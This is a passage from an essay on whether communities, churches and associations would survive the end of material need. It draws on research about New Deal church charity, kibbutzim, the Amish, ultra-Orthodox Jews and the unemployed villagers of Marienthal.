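Skocpol (1997), in *Building Community Top-down or Bottom-up?*, rejects the idea that public welfare crowds out associations. Pensions for Civil War veterans helped the Grand Army of the Republic grow, and it then helped to administer them. The American Legion campaigned for the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans to go to college, and the Legion gained members as a result. Skocpol's research team identified 55 associations that had at some point enrolled at least 1 per cent of American adults, and more than four-fifths of them still existed. However, an order can lose most of its lodges and still exist, so survival alone is weak evidence of an association's strength.

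Skocpol's examples are mostly groups that demanded public benefits or helped to run them. Skocpol and Beito could both be right, because a veterans' association helps people get money from the state, while an insurance lodge competes with the state. If a society shared out the output of its machines, people would still argue over the shares, and they might well form new associations to do so.

Those associations might not meet often, though. *A Nation of Organizers* (Skocpol, Ganz and Munson, 2000) shows that the older groups were usually federations, and an ordinary member could rise from local to national office. Since the 1960s, professionally run groups that seldom meet have increasingly replaced them. Wilson Quarterly's *The Democracy Deficit*, a summary of Skocpol's later work, credits the newer groups with giving women and minorities more of a voice in policy. The shift came decades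 after Social Security began, and Skocpol attributes it more to the growth of a professional class and changing roles for men and women than to any fall in need.

### Church charity under the New Deal

American churches were also important providers of relief until the 1930s, when Roosevelt's New Deal greatly expanded public aid. Church charity fell at the same time, but the Depression might have caused both changes. In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*, Gruber and Hungerman (2005) separated the two using the fact that states whose congressmen had served longer on the House Appropriations Committee received more relief money than others in similar trouble. When the committee's Texan chairman died unexpectedly in 1937, relief in Texas fell by 15 per cent the next year, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent elsewhere.

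Gruber and Hungerman applied this method to the accounts of six Protestant denominations from 1929 to 1939. Each extra dollar of relief per head reduced church charity by 5.7 cents per church member. Only about half of Americans were church members, so the churches gave roughly 3 cents less for every dollar the government spent. The total reduction was very small compared with New Deal spending, but it was about 30 per cent of what the churches had been giving. Church charity averaged $3.27 per member a year before the New Deal and $2.30 afterwards. The estimates imply that it would have been $3.24 without public relief.

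A second method, based on legal limits on state borrowing, gave a somewhat larger effect. The accounts are a rough measure of charity because they count everything beyond a church's running costs, including foreign missions. Still, the timing supports the result, since giving held up well through the worst of the slump and then dropped sharply in 1933, when federal relief began.

People who gave less did not necessarily leave, and a congregation may have stopped giving out food but continued to worship together. Gruber and Hungerman measured spending and did not test whether relief affected attendance or membership. The national religious census counted more church members in 1936 than in 1926, even though its coverage was worse in 1936. Churches' spending on their own upkeep also shows no clear fall in response to relief.

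Church giving displaced by public spending can also return. Gruber and Hungerman cite Hungerman's finding that when Congress cut welfare for immigrants in the 1990s, churches of one denomination spent an extra 20 to 38 cents for each dollar withdrawn. In a study of Methodist churches after the government expanded disability payments in 1991, Hungerman found that public money displaced church charity almost entirely in communities where people were similar to one another. Racially diverse communities had less church charity to displace.

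### Welfare spending and churchgoing

Gill and Lundsgaarde (2004), in *State Welfare Spending and Religiosity*, found much lower religious participation in countries that spent more on welfare, even after allowing for other aspects of modernisation. They reason that some people go to church partly for practical help and stop when they can get it elsewhere, while people who care mainly about worship keep going. Existential security theory predicts the same pattern because safer people have less need for comfort, so we can't tell from the correlation whether churches lost members who wanted comfort or members who wanted practical help.

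It may not reflect an effect of welfare. In *The between and within Effects of Social Security on Church Attendance*, te Grotenhuis (2015) followed European countries from 1980 to 1998. As social security grew, attendance fell in some countries and rose in others, with no effect on average. Rising national income seemed to matter instead. But in preliminary results for ten Western countries between 1925 and 1990, reported in *Why did religiosity decrease in the Western World during the twentieth century?*, Franck and Iannaccone found that the growth of the welfare state reduced attendance and that income had little or no effect.

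The longer period may explain the disagreement, since it includes the decades when governments built most of their welfare systems. But Franck and Iannaccone relied on adults' memories of how often they and their parents went to church decades earlier. They also report that Norwegian attendance was already low in the 1920s, before Norway had much of a welfare state. Comparing Norway with Ireland today would therefore exaggerate welfare's effect on attendance.

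### The kibbutz

The kibbutz, a type of communal settlement in Israel, took mutual aid much further than the lodges did. Members traditionally pooled all their earnings and shared them equally, which insured everyone against illness, bad luck and lack of talent. According to a Stanford Magazine account of the economist Ran Abramitzky's work, the founders accepted this more easily because they were idealistic and too young to know who would become a high earner. Their children and grandchildren were less idealistic and had a better idea of what they could earn.

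In *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off*, Abramitzky asks why equal sharing lasted when the most able members could earn more by leaving. Part of the answer is that members who left forfeited their share of the common property. Suppose one member can earn 150 and another 50, and they split the total so that each receives 100. Each also gets housing and services worth 60, but only by staying. The high earner then has 160 by staying and 150 by leaving. If debts reduce the value of the housing and services to 30, staying is worth only 130, and the high earner does better to leave.

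Many kibbutzim ran into severe debt in the 1980s, some much worse than others. Abramitzky (2007) compared them in *The Limits of Equality* and found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, and that kibbutzim that had stayed richer lost fewer people and remained more equal. The data on departures come from the 1983 and 1995 censuses, and the Bank of Israel's *Review of The Mystery of the Kibbutz* warns against generalising from that short period to the movement's whole history.

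Reducing equality could help keep a kibbutz together. In the example, if the high earner received 125 and the low earner 75, the high earner would have 155 including housing and services, and would stay. The low earner would have 105, which is less than before but more than the 80 that would remain if the high earner left. From the 1990s, most kibbutzim began paying members different wages, and by about 2010 roughly three-quarters had given up full equal sharing. Even Degania, the oldest, voted to do so in 2007.

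The reformed kibbutzim generally kept a safety net for poorer members, funded by a tax on the others, and still owned much of their land and industry jointly. Many closed their dining halls or began to charge for meals, so members who had once eaten together every day often ate at home. The kibbutz population grew again in the 2000s, as former members' families and newcomers moved in for the houses, the schools and village life. Many of these residents wanted to live in a community without sharing their finances.

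Wealth reduced the need for lodges but helped hold kibbutzim together, because kibbutz wealth belonged to the group and members lost it if they left. A secure income paid directly to everyone would give people no such reason to stay in a community. Dividends paid through villages or congregations would, though they might also trap people who wanted to leave. If human labour earned nothing, the most able members could no longer earn higher wages by leaving, and equal sharing would be much easier to sustain. Sharing would also be less useful as insurance, since everyone would already have an income.

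### Associations in the Nordic countries

Need does not seem to be the main thing holding associations together, because if it were, generous welfare states would have few of them. Sweden has one of the most generous and, according to *Föreningslivet i Sverige* ("Associational life in Sweden"), extremely high membership and activity by international standards. Kenworthy, in *Civic engagement*, finds no noteworthy relationship between the size of government and civic engagement across rich countries. Public money may even help people take part. *Welfare state expenditure and inequalities in voluntary association participation* (2011) argues that welfare states redistribute resources that people need to join. A parent with childcare and a steady income, for example, can get to choir practice more easily.

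*Volunteering and the State* (2009), however, combined surveys of individuals with data on OECD countries and found that people were less likely to volunteer where public social spending was higher. *Does public spending “crowd out” nonprofit welfare?* reports that voluntary organisations provide a smaller share of welfare services in the Nordic countries than elsewhere in the West. These findings are compatible with high membership in Nordic associations if the state has taken over work such as nursing and the associations mostly do other things, such as running football clubs and choirs.

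The Nordic countries are still an imperfect guide to life without material need. Swedes built their big popular movements in the nineteenth century, before the welfare state, and some of today's membership may be inherited habit, though SGI Network's *Nordic Civil Society* reports that more people now volunteer without becoming members. Workers in Sweden, Denmark and Finland also have a financial reason to join a trade union, because unemployment insurance there has long been voluntary and closely tied to unions. Swedish football clubs offer no such protection, so their survival is better evidence that people will keep meeting when they don't need each other's money, although most of the adult players still have jobs.

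## Communities that demand much of their members

Some communities tell their members what to wear, what to eat, whom to marry and which machines to own, whereas a Swedish football club asks for a fee and a few evenings a week. The ultra-Orthodox Jews of Israel and the Amish of North America live under many such rules. They are among the fastest-growing communities in the rich world, even though these rules might seem likely to drive people away once life outside is comfortable.

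### How costly rules can help a group

The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, offered an explanation that does not assume religious people are irrational. He treated religion as a club good, a benefit that members share and outsiders do not get, and whose quality depends on how much the members contribute. A hymn sounds better in a church full of people who know the tune. In the model, a member's welfare *U* depends on three things:

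*U* = *U*(*S*, *R*, *Q*)

*S* is secular consumption, everything a member enjoys outside the group. *R* is the member's own participation. *Q* is the quality of the group, the average participation of the other members. Time spent on *R* leaves less for *S*. A member who participates more improves *Q* for everyone else but not for themselves, so each member has too little reason to take part.

Suppose people have five free evenings a week. A committed person gets 6 points of welfare from each evening out and 5 from each evening with the group. She also gets 3 points for every evening that the average other member attends, whether or not she attends herself. If everyone attends all five evenings, each has 25 + 15 = 40 points. But a member who goes out every night while the others attend has 30 + 15 = 45. Going out is better for each person whatever the others do, so nobody attends and everyone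 ends up with 30.

A rule can help by making evenings out less enjoyable, for example by requiring members to wear conspicuous clothes or avoid restaurant food. If the rule lowers the value of an evening out from 6 points to 4, committed members prefer the group and attend every night.

There are also half-hearted people, who get only 1 point from an evening with the group but like belonging if the group is lively. Under the moderate rule they can join, go out every night and get 20 points, plus whatever they get from the group's liveliness. Outside the group they would have 30, so they keep joining until average attendance has dropped to three and a third evenings and a third of the members never come. A stricter rule, which lowers an evening out to 2 points, leaves them with at most 25 points, 10 from going out and 15 from the group's liveliness, so they stay away.

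| Rule on life outside | Value of a member's evening out | Who joins | Average evenings attended | Welfare of a committed member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Anyone | 0 | 30 |
| Moderate | 4 | Two committed people for every half-hearted one | 3⅓ | 35 |
| Strict | 2 | Committed people only | 5 | 40 |

These invented numbers overstate the benefits of strictness, because the committed members never go out and so lose nothing when the rule gets stricter. Real members have jobs and relatives outside the group, and a group can be too strict for them. Most members would also say that they keep the rules because God commands it. That may well be true, and it is compatible with the model, which is meant to explain which groups thrive and explains little about why people believe.

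### The model under abundance

Iannaccone's model describes people whose time is worth money. Applying it to a society where labour earns nothing is an extrapolation, and the results are mixed.

Suppose half the value of an evening out came from overtime pay. Without wages, the evening is worth 3 points instead of 6, and committed members attend every night without a rule. But the half-hearted become harder to keep out. They now get 15 points outside the group, and they would still get 15 inside a lively one even if a rule made their evenings out worthless. The group would need to demand a further sacrifice to deter them, such as a fast, a vow of poverty or a move to a remote village.

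Giving time also becomes a weaker sign of commitment. Someone who spends three years in a seminary today gives up three years' pay, which few people would do unless they were committed. If nobody could earn anything, they would give up only the other things they could have done with that time.

But those other ways may get much better. If machines made an evening out worth 9 points, an outsider would have 45, more than the 40 that even the liveliest group can offer. The group could spoil evenings out only for people who stayed. *Exporting Christianity*, by Gordon Hanson and Chong Xiang, uses a similar model to predict that strict denominations will have more members in countries where secular goods are expensive. By the same reasoning, cheap and excellent entertainment would favour lenient churches.

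A strict group whose members came partly for loans and job contacts would have the same problem as the imaginary lodge, because people with a secure income would need that help less.

### Requirements and survival in communes

Communes are a good test of the model because every member can gain by leaving the work to others. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted the sacrifices each one required, such as giving up alcohol, meat, private property or sex, and compared the count with how long it lasted. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but requiring more made no clear difference among secular communes.

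Costly rules did not work in secular communes as they did in religious ones, which suggests that they do more than screen out the half-hearted. Sosis and Bressler suggested that a rule needs to be sacred to its followers. A commune that bans coffee for the sake of efficiency has to defend the ban whenever somebody wants a cup, but not if its members believe God forbids coffee. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) describes another explanation, from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. They argued that religious communes promise their main reward in the next life, so members cannot easily find out that the promise was false, whereas secular communes have to make life better within a few years.

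The historical data have weaknesses. A commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules and to write them down for historians to count. Several of the long-lived religious communes consisted of German-speaking immigrants who had belonged to the same congregation before they crossed the Atlantic and might have stayed together under laxer rules.

Bader and colleagues traced 454 communes listed in a 1995 directory to see which still existed in 2000. Of the religious communes, 86 per cent had survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. After the researchers controlled for factors including each commune's age, size and land ownership, religion had no statistically significant effect on survival. Neither did joining fees or compulsory income sharing, which are the kind of costly requirements Iannaccone had in mind.

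This is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds. Missing answers cut the sample for that analysis to 233, and the estimates were imprecise. Communes that charged a joining fee had about twice the odds of survival, and religious communes had about one and a half times the odds, though both differences could be due to chance. Bader and colleagues also left out 96 communes they could not trace, many of which had probably closed.

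### Study and sacrifice among the ultra-Orthodox

Ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, follow strict rules about food, dress, the Sabbath and contact with secular culture. In Israel many of the men study religious texts full time in a yeshiva, or in a *kollel* after they marry. They live on stipends, child allowances, donations and their wives' wages. No other large modern population has so many able-bodied men who study instead of working.

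In *Subsidized Sacrifice*, the economist Eli Berman (1999) asked why fathers of poor families would study full time. In 1996 about 60 per cent of ultra-Orthodox men aged 25 to 54 in Israel did so, up from 41 per cent in 1980, and they stayed until the age of 40 on average. Students could put off military service, which explains part of the pattern, but exemptions became permanent at 41 at the latest, and 46 per cent of men aged 41 to 45 were still studying. Love of learning did not seem to explain the rest, because ultra-Orthodox men abroad rarely studied past 25. In Montreal's Hasidic community, which is also ultra-Orthodox, only 6 per cent of men over 25 were full-time students.

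Berman's answer extends Iannaccone's model. The ultra-Orthodox insure one another to an unusual degree, with interest-free loans, visits to the sick and help in finding a spouse. They therefore need to know who is committed, and a man shows that he is by giving up years of earnings.

Suppose a community's help is worth $60,000 over a lifetime to a half-hearted man, and each year of study costs him $20,000 in lost wages. Three years of study cancel the gain, so a community that expects three years can keep him out. If the state then gives students stipends and draft exemptions worth $15,000 a year, study costs him only $5,000 a year, and the community must expect twelve years to keep him out. The state has spent a great deal, the community is no better at recognising its committed members, and those members have lost nine more years of work.

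The amounts are invented, but Berman had some evidence that subsidies matter. In 1984 Shas, a new party for ultra-Orthodox Jews with roots in Arab countries (Sephardim), entered politics and won large sums for its own schools and yeshivas. Full-time study among Sephardi ultra-Orthodox men rose from 38 to 54 per cent between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. Among those of European descent, who already had such funding, it rose from 47 to 54 per cent. The average number of children per woman rose from 4.6 to 6.6 among the Sephardim and by 0.7 among the others. But Shas drew in many new supporters over those years, so some of the change may be a selection effect.

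The economist Yoram Weiss objected that a community must know a man quite well by the time he is 40. Berman replied that students say they have not been tested until they leave, and that fathers of that age need the community's goodwill because they will soon have to buy flats for their children. The reply is reasonable, but habit could explain the same behaviour. Once most of a man's neighbours study until 40, leaving at 30 looks like a failure, however much he would lose by staying.

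### Work, poverty and wellbeing since then

Berman forecast in 1999 that the ultra-Orthodox population would double every 15 or 16 years, and that public support could not keep up. The population has grown at almost exactly the rate he predicted. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts it at 750,000 in 2009 and about 1.45 million in 2025, or 14 per cent of Israelis. Both figures are well above Berman's, probably because the two sources identify the ultra-Orthodox in different ways.

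The bankruptcy he feared has not happened. The share of ultra-Orthodox men with jobs rose from about a third in 2002 to 52 per cent by 2015, which Cahaner and Malach attribute to economic need and to policies that encouraged work. It has hardly changed since then, and was 54 per cent in 2025. The number of yeshiva and kollel students grew by more than 70 per cent between 2013 and 2023. Cahaner and Malach think the likely reason is increased state support, an effect that Berman's analysis would predict.

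Ultra-Orthodox families are poorer than other Jewish families, though perhaps less deprived than their incomes suggest. A third were below the poverty line in 2023, compared with 14 per cent of other Jewish families. The gap in access to food was smaller. In 2024, 25 per cent of ultra-Orthodox households had trouble affording enough food, compared with 19 per cent of other Jewish households. Gifts and cheap community shops may explain why this gap is smaller than the gap in poverty. Forty per cent of ultra-Orthodox Jews volunteer, compared with 23 per cent of other Jews.

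Ultra-Orthodox Jews also seem content. Cahaner and Malach report that roughly a quarter of them are satisfied with their economic situation, about the same share as among other Jews, although their income per head is less than half as high. In the Central Bureau of Statistics' social surveys, ultra-Orthodox adults regularly report more satisfaction with their lives than other Jews do. But the ultra-Orthodox results exclude unhappy people who have already left the community, and members of a religion that teaches gratitude may be reluctant to complain to an interviewer.

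This is encouraging evidence for anyone who hopes that people freed from work will turn to study. The large qualification is that in many families the husband is free to study because his wife has to earn a living. Ultra-Orthodox women have 6.5 children on average, and about 81 per cent of them have jobs, roughly the same share as among other Jewish women.

### The conscription dispute

Most Israeli Jews regard military service as a shared duty, and the exemption for students has been a grievance for decades. Israel's first government granted it to about 400 men, many of them refugees from destroyed European yeshivas, and a later government removed the limit on numbers in 1977. In June 2024, during the Gaza war, the High Court ruled that the state had no legal basis for continuing the exemption. Only 2,560 ultra-Orthodox men entered the army that year, and Cahaner and Malach think most of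 them no longer considered themselves ultra-Orthodox.

Parliament passed a temporary ban on arresting ultra-Orthodox draft evaders in July 2026, according to Nerozzi's *Knesset passes bill banning arrest of ultra-orthodox Jews who refuse to serve* (2026). The High Court froze the law within a day, Bandel and Freid reported in *High Court freezes law shielding ultra-Orthodox draft dodgers from arrest* (2026). By early December the Yashar party and United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party, were discussing a new basic law with constitutional standing. It would permanently exempt Torah students and require everyone else to enlist, according to Israel National News' *How a draft exemption for haredi yeshiva students will become law* (2026). Lawmakers have accused Yashar's negotiators of giving in, and the deal still needs the rabbis' approval, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot’s conscription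 deal sparks Yashar backlash over sweeping exemptions* (2026).

Berman's analysis implies that such a law would be a mistake even for the ultra-Orthodox. A permanent exemption that depends on studying makes study more attractive to the less committed, so the most committed would have to study longer, or give up something else, to stand out. He proposed drafting everyone on equal terms and compensating poor families through benefits open to all Israelis. In his model the community would lose nothing, because the sacrifice it demands would shrink with the subsidy. Its leaders evidently disagree. They value study for its own sake and fear that the army would turn young men secular.

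### How the Amish choose their technology

The Amish descend from Swiss and German Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise only people old enough to choose. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that the Amish population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 401,000 in 2024. Women have around six children on average, and roughly 85 per cent of the children join the church as adults.

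Each Amish church district decides which modern technologies to allow, though outsiders often suppose that the Amish reject modern technology as such. A district is a group of perhaps 20 to 40 families who worship in one another's homes. Its rules, called the *Ordnung*, are mostly unwritten. Members reaffirm them twice a year before communion, and the district postpones communion if the disagreement is serious. The bishop and ministers have much influence, but a change normally needs the support of nearly everyone. Districts sometimes let a few families try a device for a while, watch what happens and then forbid it.

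When the Amish decide whether to allow a device, they mostly consider what it would do to the community. Many districts forbid members to own a car but allow them to ride in one. A family with a car could work, shop and make friends thirty miles away, while families with horses have to live near each other. A telephone in the kitchen would interrupt meals and replace visits, so several families may share one in a hut at the end of a lane. Many workshops run their tools on compressed air, because members object less to powered machinery than to a wire connecting the house to the outside world.

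They have treated social insurance in the same way. Amish leaders asked Congress to exempt them from Social Security because they believed that caring for the old was the church's duty. In 1965 Congress exempted those who were self-employed. Members still help to pay each other's hospital bills and rebuild each other's barns. The lodges lost a reason to exist when the state took over their work, but the Amish refused the state's help and so continued to depend on one another. A community in a post-scarcity society could do the same, although it would have to keep refusing free help that its neighbours accepted.

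Evidence from the Amish fits Iannaccone's model. In *An Amish Paradox* (2010), Charles Hurst and David McConnell describe the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, where Amish churches vary in strictness. The permissive New Order churches lose far more of their children than the stricter ones. But children in stricter churches also know fewer outsiders, so they may stay because leaving is harder rather than because their church is livelier.

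### Whether such groups will inherit the future

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that strict religious groups will eventually reverse secularisation by having more children and keeping most of them in the faith. In recent essays, the economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly that the world's dominant culture is drifting into unsustainable habits, especially very low fertility, and has few rivals left to expose its mistakes. He expects small, insular and fertile groups such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox to replace it over the next few centuries.

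Both arguments rest on a simple sum. If a group gains few converts and nearly all its children survive, then

growth per generation = (children per woman ÷ 2) × retention

where retention is the share of children who stay as adults. With six children and 85 per cent retention, the Amish multiply by 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 in each generation. Their actual growth since 2000 comes to about 2.6 times over 28 years, so the formula works well for them.

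| A group of 1,000 people | Children per woman | Retention | Growth per generation | Size after four generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding, on current Amish figures | 6 | 85% | 2.55 | 42,300 |
| The same, with half the children | 3 | 85% | 1.28 | 2,600 |
| The same, but half of them leave | 6 | 50% | 1.50 | 5,100 |
| Lenient, in a country with low fertility | 1.6 | 90% | 0.72 | 270 |

Growth like this takes a long time to change a large country. At the current rate, there would be about 17 million Amish after four generations, or a little over a century, still a small minority of Americans. They would need about two hundred years to approach the present population of the United States. Israel could change much sooner, because one in seven Israelis is already ultra-Orthodox. The Israel Democracy Institute projects that the ultra-Orthodox will be 24 per cent of the population by 2050,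 according to All Israel News.

Fertility may not stay high for that long. Ultra-Orthodox women had 7.5 children on average in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023. The Hutterites, communal Anabaptist farmers on the northern plains, had about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century and roughly half as many by its end, without giving up their religion or their shared property. Kaufmann and Hanson could reply that selection continues inside each group. The families who have the most children and keep them in the faith make up more of the next generation, so the average may fall and later recover. That is plausible, but nobody has tracked a modern group long enough to see such a recovery.

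These groups also depend on the societies they hope to outgrow. Ultra-Orthodox households pay a third as much in income tax and in social and health insurance as other Israeli households, and other Israelis do most of the fighting. The ultra-Orthodox are projected to be 40 per cent of those eligible for military service by 2050, which would make a general exemption very hard to maintain. The Amish pay most taxes and support themselves, but many Amish men no longer farm, and they sell furniture to outsiders and build houses for them. The Amish also rely on outsiders' hospitals.

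Abundance would remove part of this difficulty. If machines produced nearly everything, a country could easily afford to support many scholars, and it might not need their sons as soldiers. But machines could also undercut Amish carpenters. Population would be a poorer guide to a culture's power, since a small rich group that owned machines could matter more than a large poor one.

### The cost of leaving

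High retention does not prove that members are happy, because those who leave can lose ties to their family and community. Amish churches shun adults who break their baptismal vow, and relatives may refuse to eat at the same table as them. Those who never took the vow are not formally shunned. People who leave ultra-Orthodoxy often lose contact with their parents, and sometimes with their children after a divorce.

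Schooling makes leaving harder still. Only 16 per cent of ultra-Orthodox boys take even one of Israel's school-leaving exams, compared with 86 per cent of pupils in the state systems. Amish children normally finish school at about 14, which the United States Supreme Court allowed in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had considered the parents' wishes but not the children's. He thought a child who might want to be a pianist or an astronaut should have a say before the parents closed off that choice.

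If everyone had a secure income, people would lose much less by leaving these communities. A young man who left a yeshiva knowing no mathematics would be no worse off financially than anyone else, because nobody would need a qualification to make a living. He would still lose his family, just as a kibbutz member who moved away lost a share of the common property. Retention would probably fall, and the people who stayed would do so more willingly. In the table, a demanding group still grows if retention falls from 85 to 50 per cent, but only while its women have more than four children each.

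### Choosing a tradition on purpose

The columnist Ross Douthat made a related prediction about ordinary traditions in *An Age of Extinction Is Coming. Here's How to Survive* (2025), an essay in *The New York Times*. He argued that customs people follow only out of habit will die out, and that those that survive will be the ones people keep up deliberately and with some intensity. He described digital life as a bottleneck for every culture. People once went to the local church, married and had children partly because everyone around them did. In his view, screens now offer an easier substitute for each of these, and AI will offer better ones.

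The Amish fit this description well, since they have argued about the effects of each new device for more than a century. The ultra-Orthodox fit it less well. Their rabbis have campaigned against the internet, but the share of adults who use it rose from 28 per cent in 2008–2009 to 69 per cent, while the community kept growing by about 4 per cent a year. This period may be too short to show how the internet affects the community, because most people who grew up with a smartphone in the house have not yet raised children.

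Douthat is probably right that habit alone will be a weak defence against very good entertainment, but deliberate choice alone is not much of a defence either. People choose to join communes, yet Bader and colleagues cite a count of 143 American communes founded before 1900 in which only 17 per cent of the secular ones lasted ten years. The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox combine deliberate rules with large families, neighbours who notice when someone is absent, and children who grow up knowing little else.

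## What jobs provide besides pay

A job requires people to be somewhere at a set time, among others they did not choose, and somebody will ask questions if they don't turn up. Among the Amish, neighbours notice when someone is absent, but for most people in rich countries, colleagues do this more reliably. If work supplies much of the order and company in people's lives, ending the need for it could weaken communal life even among people with plenty of money.

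The social psychologist Marie Jahoda made the best-known version of this argument. She called pay the manifest function of a job. The latent functions are what a job provides besides pay, usually without anyone planning it. Kunze and Suppa (2017), in *Bowling alone or bowling at all?*, list Jahoda's five:

- a time structure
- social contacts
- a sense of shared purpose
- status and identity
- regular activity

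A choir or a congregation can provide all of these to some degree, but Jahoda argued that employment provides them to nearly everyone and makes them compulsory. A singer who feels low can skip a rehearsal, but will probably still go to work. Jahoda thought leisure activities were a fine complement to a job but "not functional alternatives to work". If she is right, the hopeful argument is wrong that work mainly crowds out better activities, because people may need a job to enjoy them.

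### Marienthal after the factory closed

Jahoda developed her theory from a study she helped carry out in Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna. The village, which had 1,486 inhabitants in 1932, had grown up around a textile mill founded in 1830. The mill closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930, and most of the villagers lost their jobs. Until then Marienthal had been lively. Its people danced, acted, argued about politics and often went to the theatre in Vienna, and the workers had built a Montessori nursery for their children.

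Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* is based on research in a single village. One researcher lived there for about six weeks from December 1931, and others collected material until May. The team kept a file on each of the 478 families, recorded the life histories of 62 people and asked 80 to write down how they had spent a day. They also went through shop accounts, library records and membership lists. Every researcher had to do something useful for the village, so the team handed out clothes, ran a free medical clinic and taught pattern design.

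Library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had recently acquired more books. Jahoda and colleagues reported that the average reader borrowed 3.23 volumes in 1929 and 1.60 in 1931, which would account for the whole fall even if the number of readers had stayed the same. They nevertheless attributed the fall mainly to a loss of readers.

Clubs lost members too. Between 1927 and 1931 membership fell by 33 per cent in the Social Democratic Party, 52 per cent in the German nationalist athletic club and 62 per cent in the glee club. Fees were not the main reason, since the clubs had cut them to almost nothing for unemployed members. The glee club's figure is misleading because many of its singers were office staff who moved away when the mill closed. The groups that held steady or grew mostly saved their members money, meeting a material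 need as the American lodges did in their early years. The cycling club, which helped with compulsory insurance, kept its numbers, and a society that covered the cost of cremation grew by 19 per cent.

The men seemed to lose their sense of time. Most no longer wore a watch, and one man, accounting for his late morning, wrote only that "in the meantime midday comes around". The researchers also hid at a window and timed people who walked down the main street without stopping. Of 33 men, 18 walked at about two miles an hour and only seven at three, while ten of the 17 women walked at three. In a separate count, 39 of 68 men stopped at least three times, but only three of 32 women did.

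The women had housework to do, so Jahoda and colleagues described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. Many had once done the same housework late at night after eight hours in the mill. Even so, they said they wanted to go back to the mill, and several added that money was not the only reason.

Even the days of the week became less distinct. People had borrowed more library books on Sundays and holidays, but by 1932 the librarian could hardly see a difference between those days and the rest. The fortnightly relief payment had become the important date. Sunday had apparently been special partly because people worked on the other days, which suggests that any tradition that depends on a contrast with working days could weaken as work declines.

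### What Marienthal shows about free time

Marienthal is the strongest historical case against the hopeful argument because its people had so much of what that argument requires. They had a library, clubs and a theatre group, they knew how to use them, and they were all free at the same time. Yet the manager of the theatre group said he now had to force its actors to perform, although they had far more time than before. Missing skills, missing institutions and clashing timetables cannot explain this. The mill also hadn't singled out unsociable people for dismissal, because it closed and all its workers lost their jobs.

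Poverty is the obvious alternative explanation. Relief averaged about a quarter of normal wages, and it could run out. One seven-year-old missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. A third of the children doctors examined were in poor health. A mother who used to know most of the books in the library said she read less because "we have other problems these days". People may stop reading because they are worried about food, a reason that would not apply to those with a secure income.

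Paul Lazarsfeld, who co-wrote the study, admitted forty years later that the team had probably lacked good sampling procedures and had sorted people into types by intuition. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) adds that later admirers largely overlooked the study's political origins among Austrian Marxists. Neither point casts much doubt on the library records or membership lists, which the researchers could count without interpreting.

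Some communal life survived. About 80 men a day went to the Workmen's Club, mostly to play cards and chess. One December evening they stayed until eleven, telling increasingly absurd stories about poaching, ghosts and a tiger turned inside out. About fifty women came to a course in pattern design, and the researchers extended it because it was popular. The women had less free time than the men, so their enthusiasm suggests that an organiser and a definite task mattered more than having time to spare.

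### Later studies of job loss

Marienthal was one village in a severe slump, but later research also found that people take less part in community life after losing a job. Jennie Brand and Sarah Burgard followed 4,373 people who had left Wisconsin high schools in 1957. According to the University of Michigan's *Burgard and Brand’s work finds social toll for job layoffs*, people who had lost a job through a layoff or closure were 35 per cent less likely to be involved in their communities than those who never had. Participation fell most in youth and community groups, followed by churches and church groups.

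Pacific Standard's *Lose Your Job, Lose Contact With Your Community* reports that in the mid-1970s about a quarter of the workers who later lost a job took part in youth groups or community centres, as did about a quarter of those who kept theirs. By 1992 the share had fallen to 12 per cent among those who had lost a job and 19 per cent among those who had not. The similar starting rates make it less likely that employers had dismissed people who were already less sociable.

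However, the effect lasted long after most of these people could have found other work, so missing the latent functions of a job cannot be the whole explanation. Brand suggested that laid-off workers feel society has broken its side of a bargain. If so, how people leave work matters as well as whether they leave. Even a society that became rich and secure could have a generation of workers who lost their jobs along the way and never went back to their clubs.

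Kunze and Suppa used a German survey that interviews about 20,000 people every year to compare the same people before and after they became unemployed between 1991 and 2011. They looked separately at those whose workplace had closed. After becoming unemployed, people went less often to the cinema, concerts and the theatre, but they saw friends more often and gave them more help. Volunteering and sport did not change significantly. For people whose workplace had closed, the effects were on average about 80 per cent as large as those of having a baby.

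Unemployed people's increase in socialising faded after about four years, but the fall in their public outings lasted. Unemployment therefore seems to move people's social lives into the home more than it ends them. *Who Is Bowling Alone?* (Kunze and Suppa, 2020) found that the effect on public activities varied a good deal around the average.

The result for volunteering conflicts with many simpler comparisons. The Society Pages reports that jobless people volunteer less, attend fewer meetings and seldom lead local organisations. Those comparisons may partly reflect a selection effect, because poor health or a lack of connections can keep people out of both work and local organisations. Kunze and Suppa avoided much of this problem by following the same people over time.

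In time-diary studies by Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller, which Kunze and Suppa summarise, unemployed people spent considerably more time than workers on housework and leisure, including television and socialising. This extra time disappeared when they found a job. The sociologist Cristobal Young found that unemployed people spent most of their additional free time alone. Both findings can be true, since someone with eight more free hours a day could spend one with friends and the other seven alone.

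### The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl

Marienthal now belongs to the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a guaranteed job there to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, arranged the first 62 participants in 31 similar pairs and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. After a training course, participants took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise. Everyone who was offered a job accepted it.

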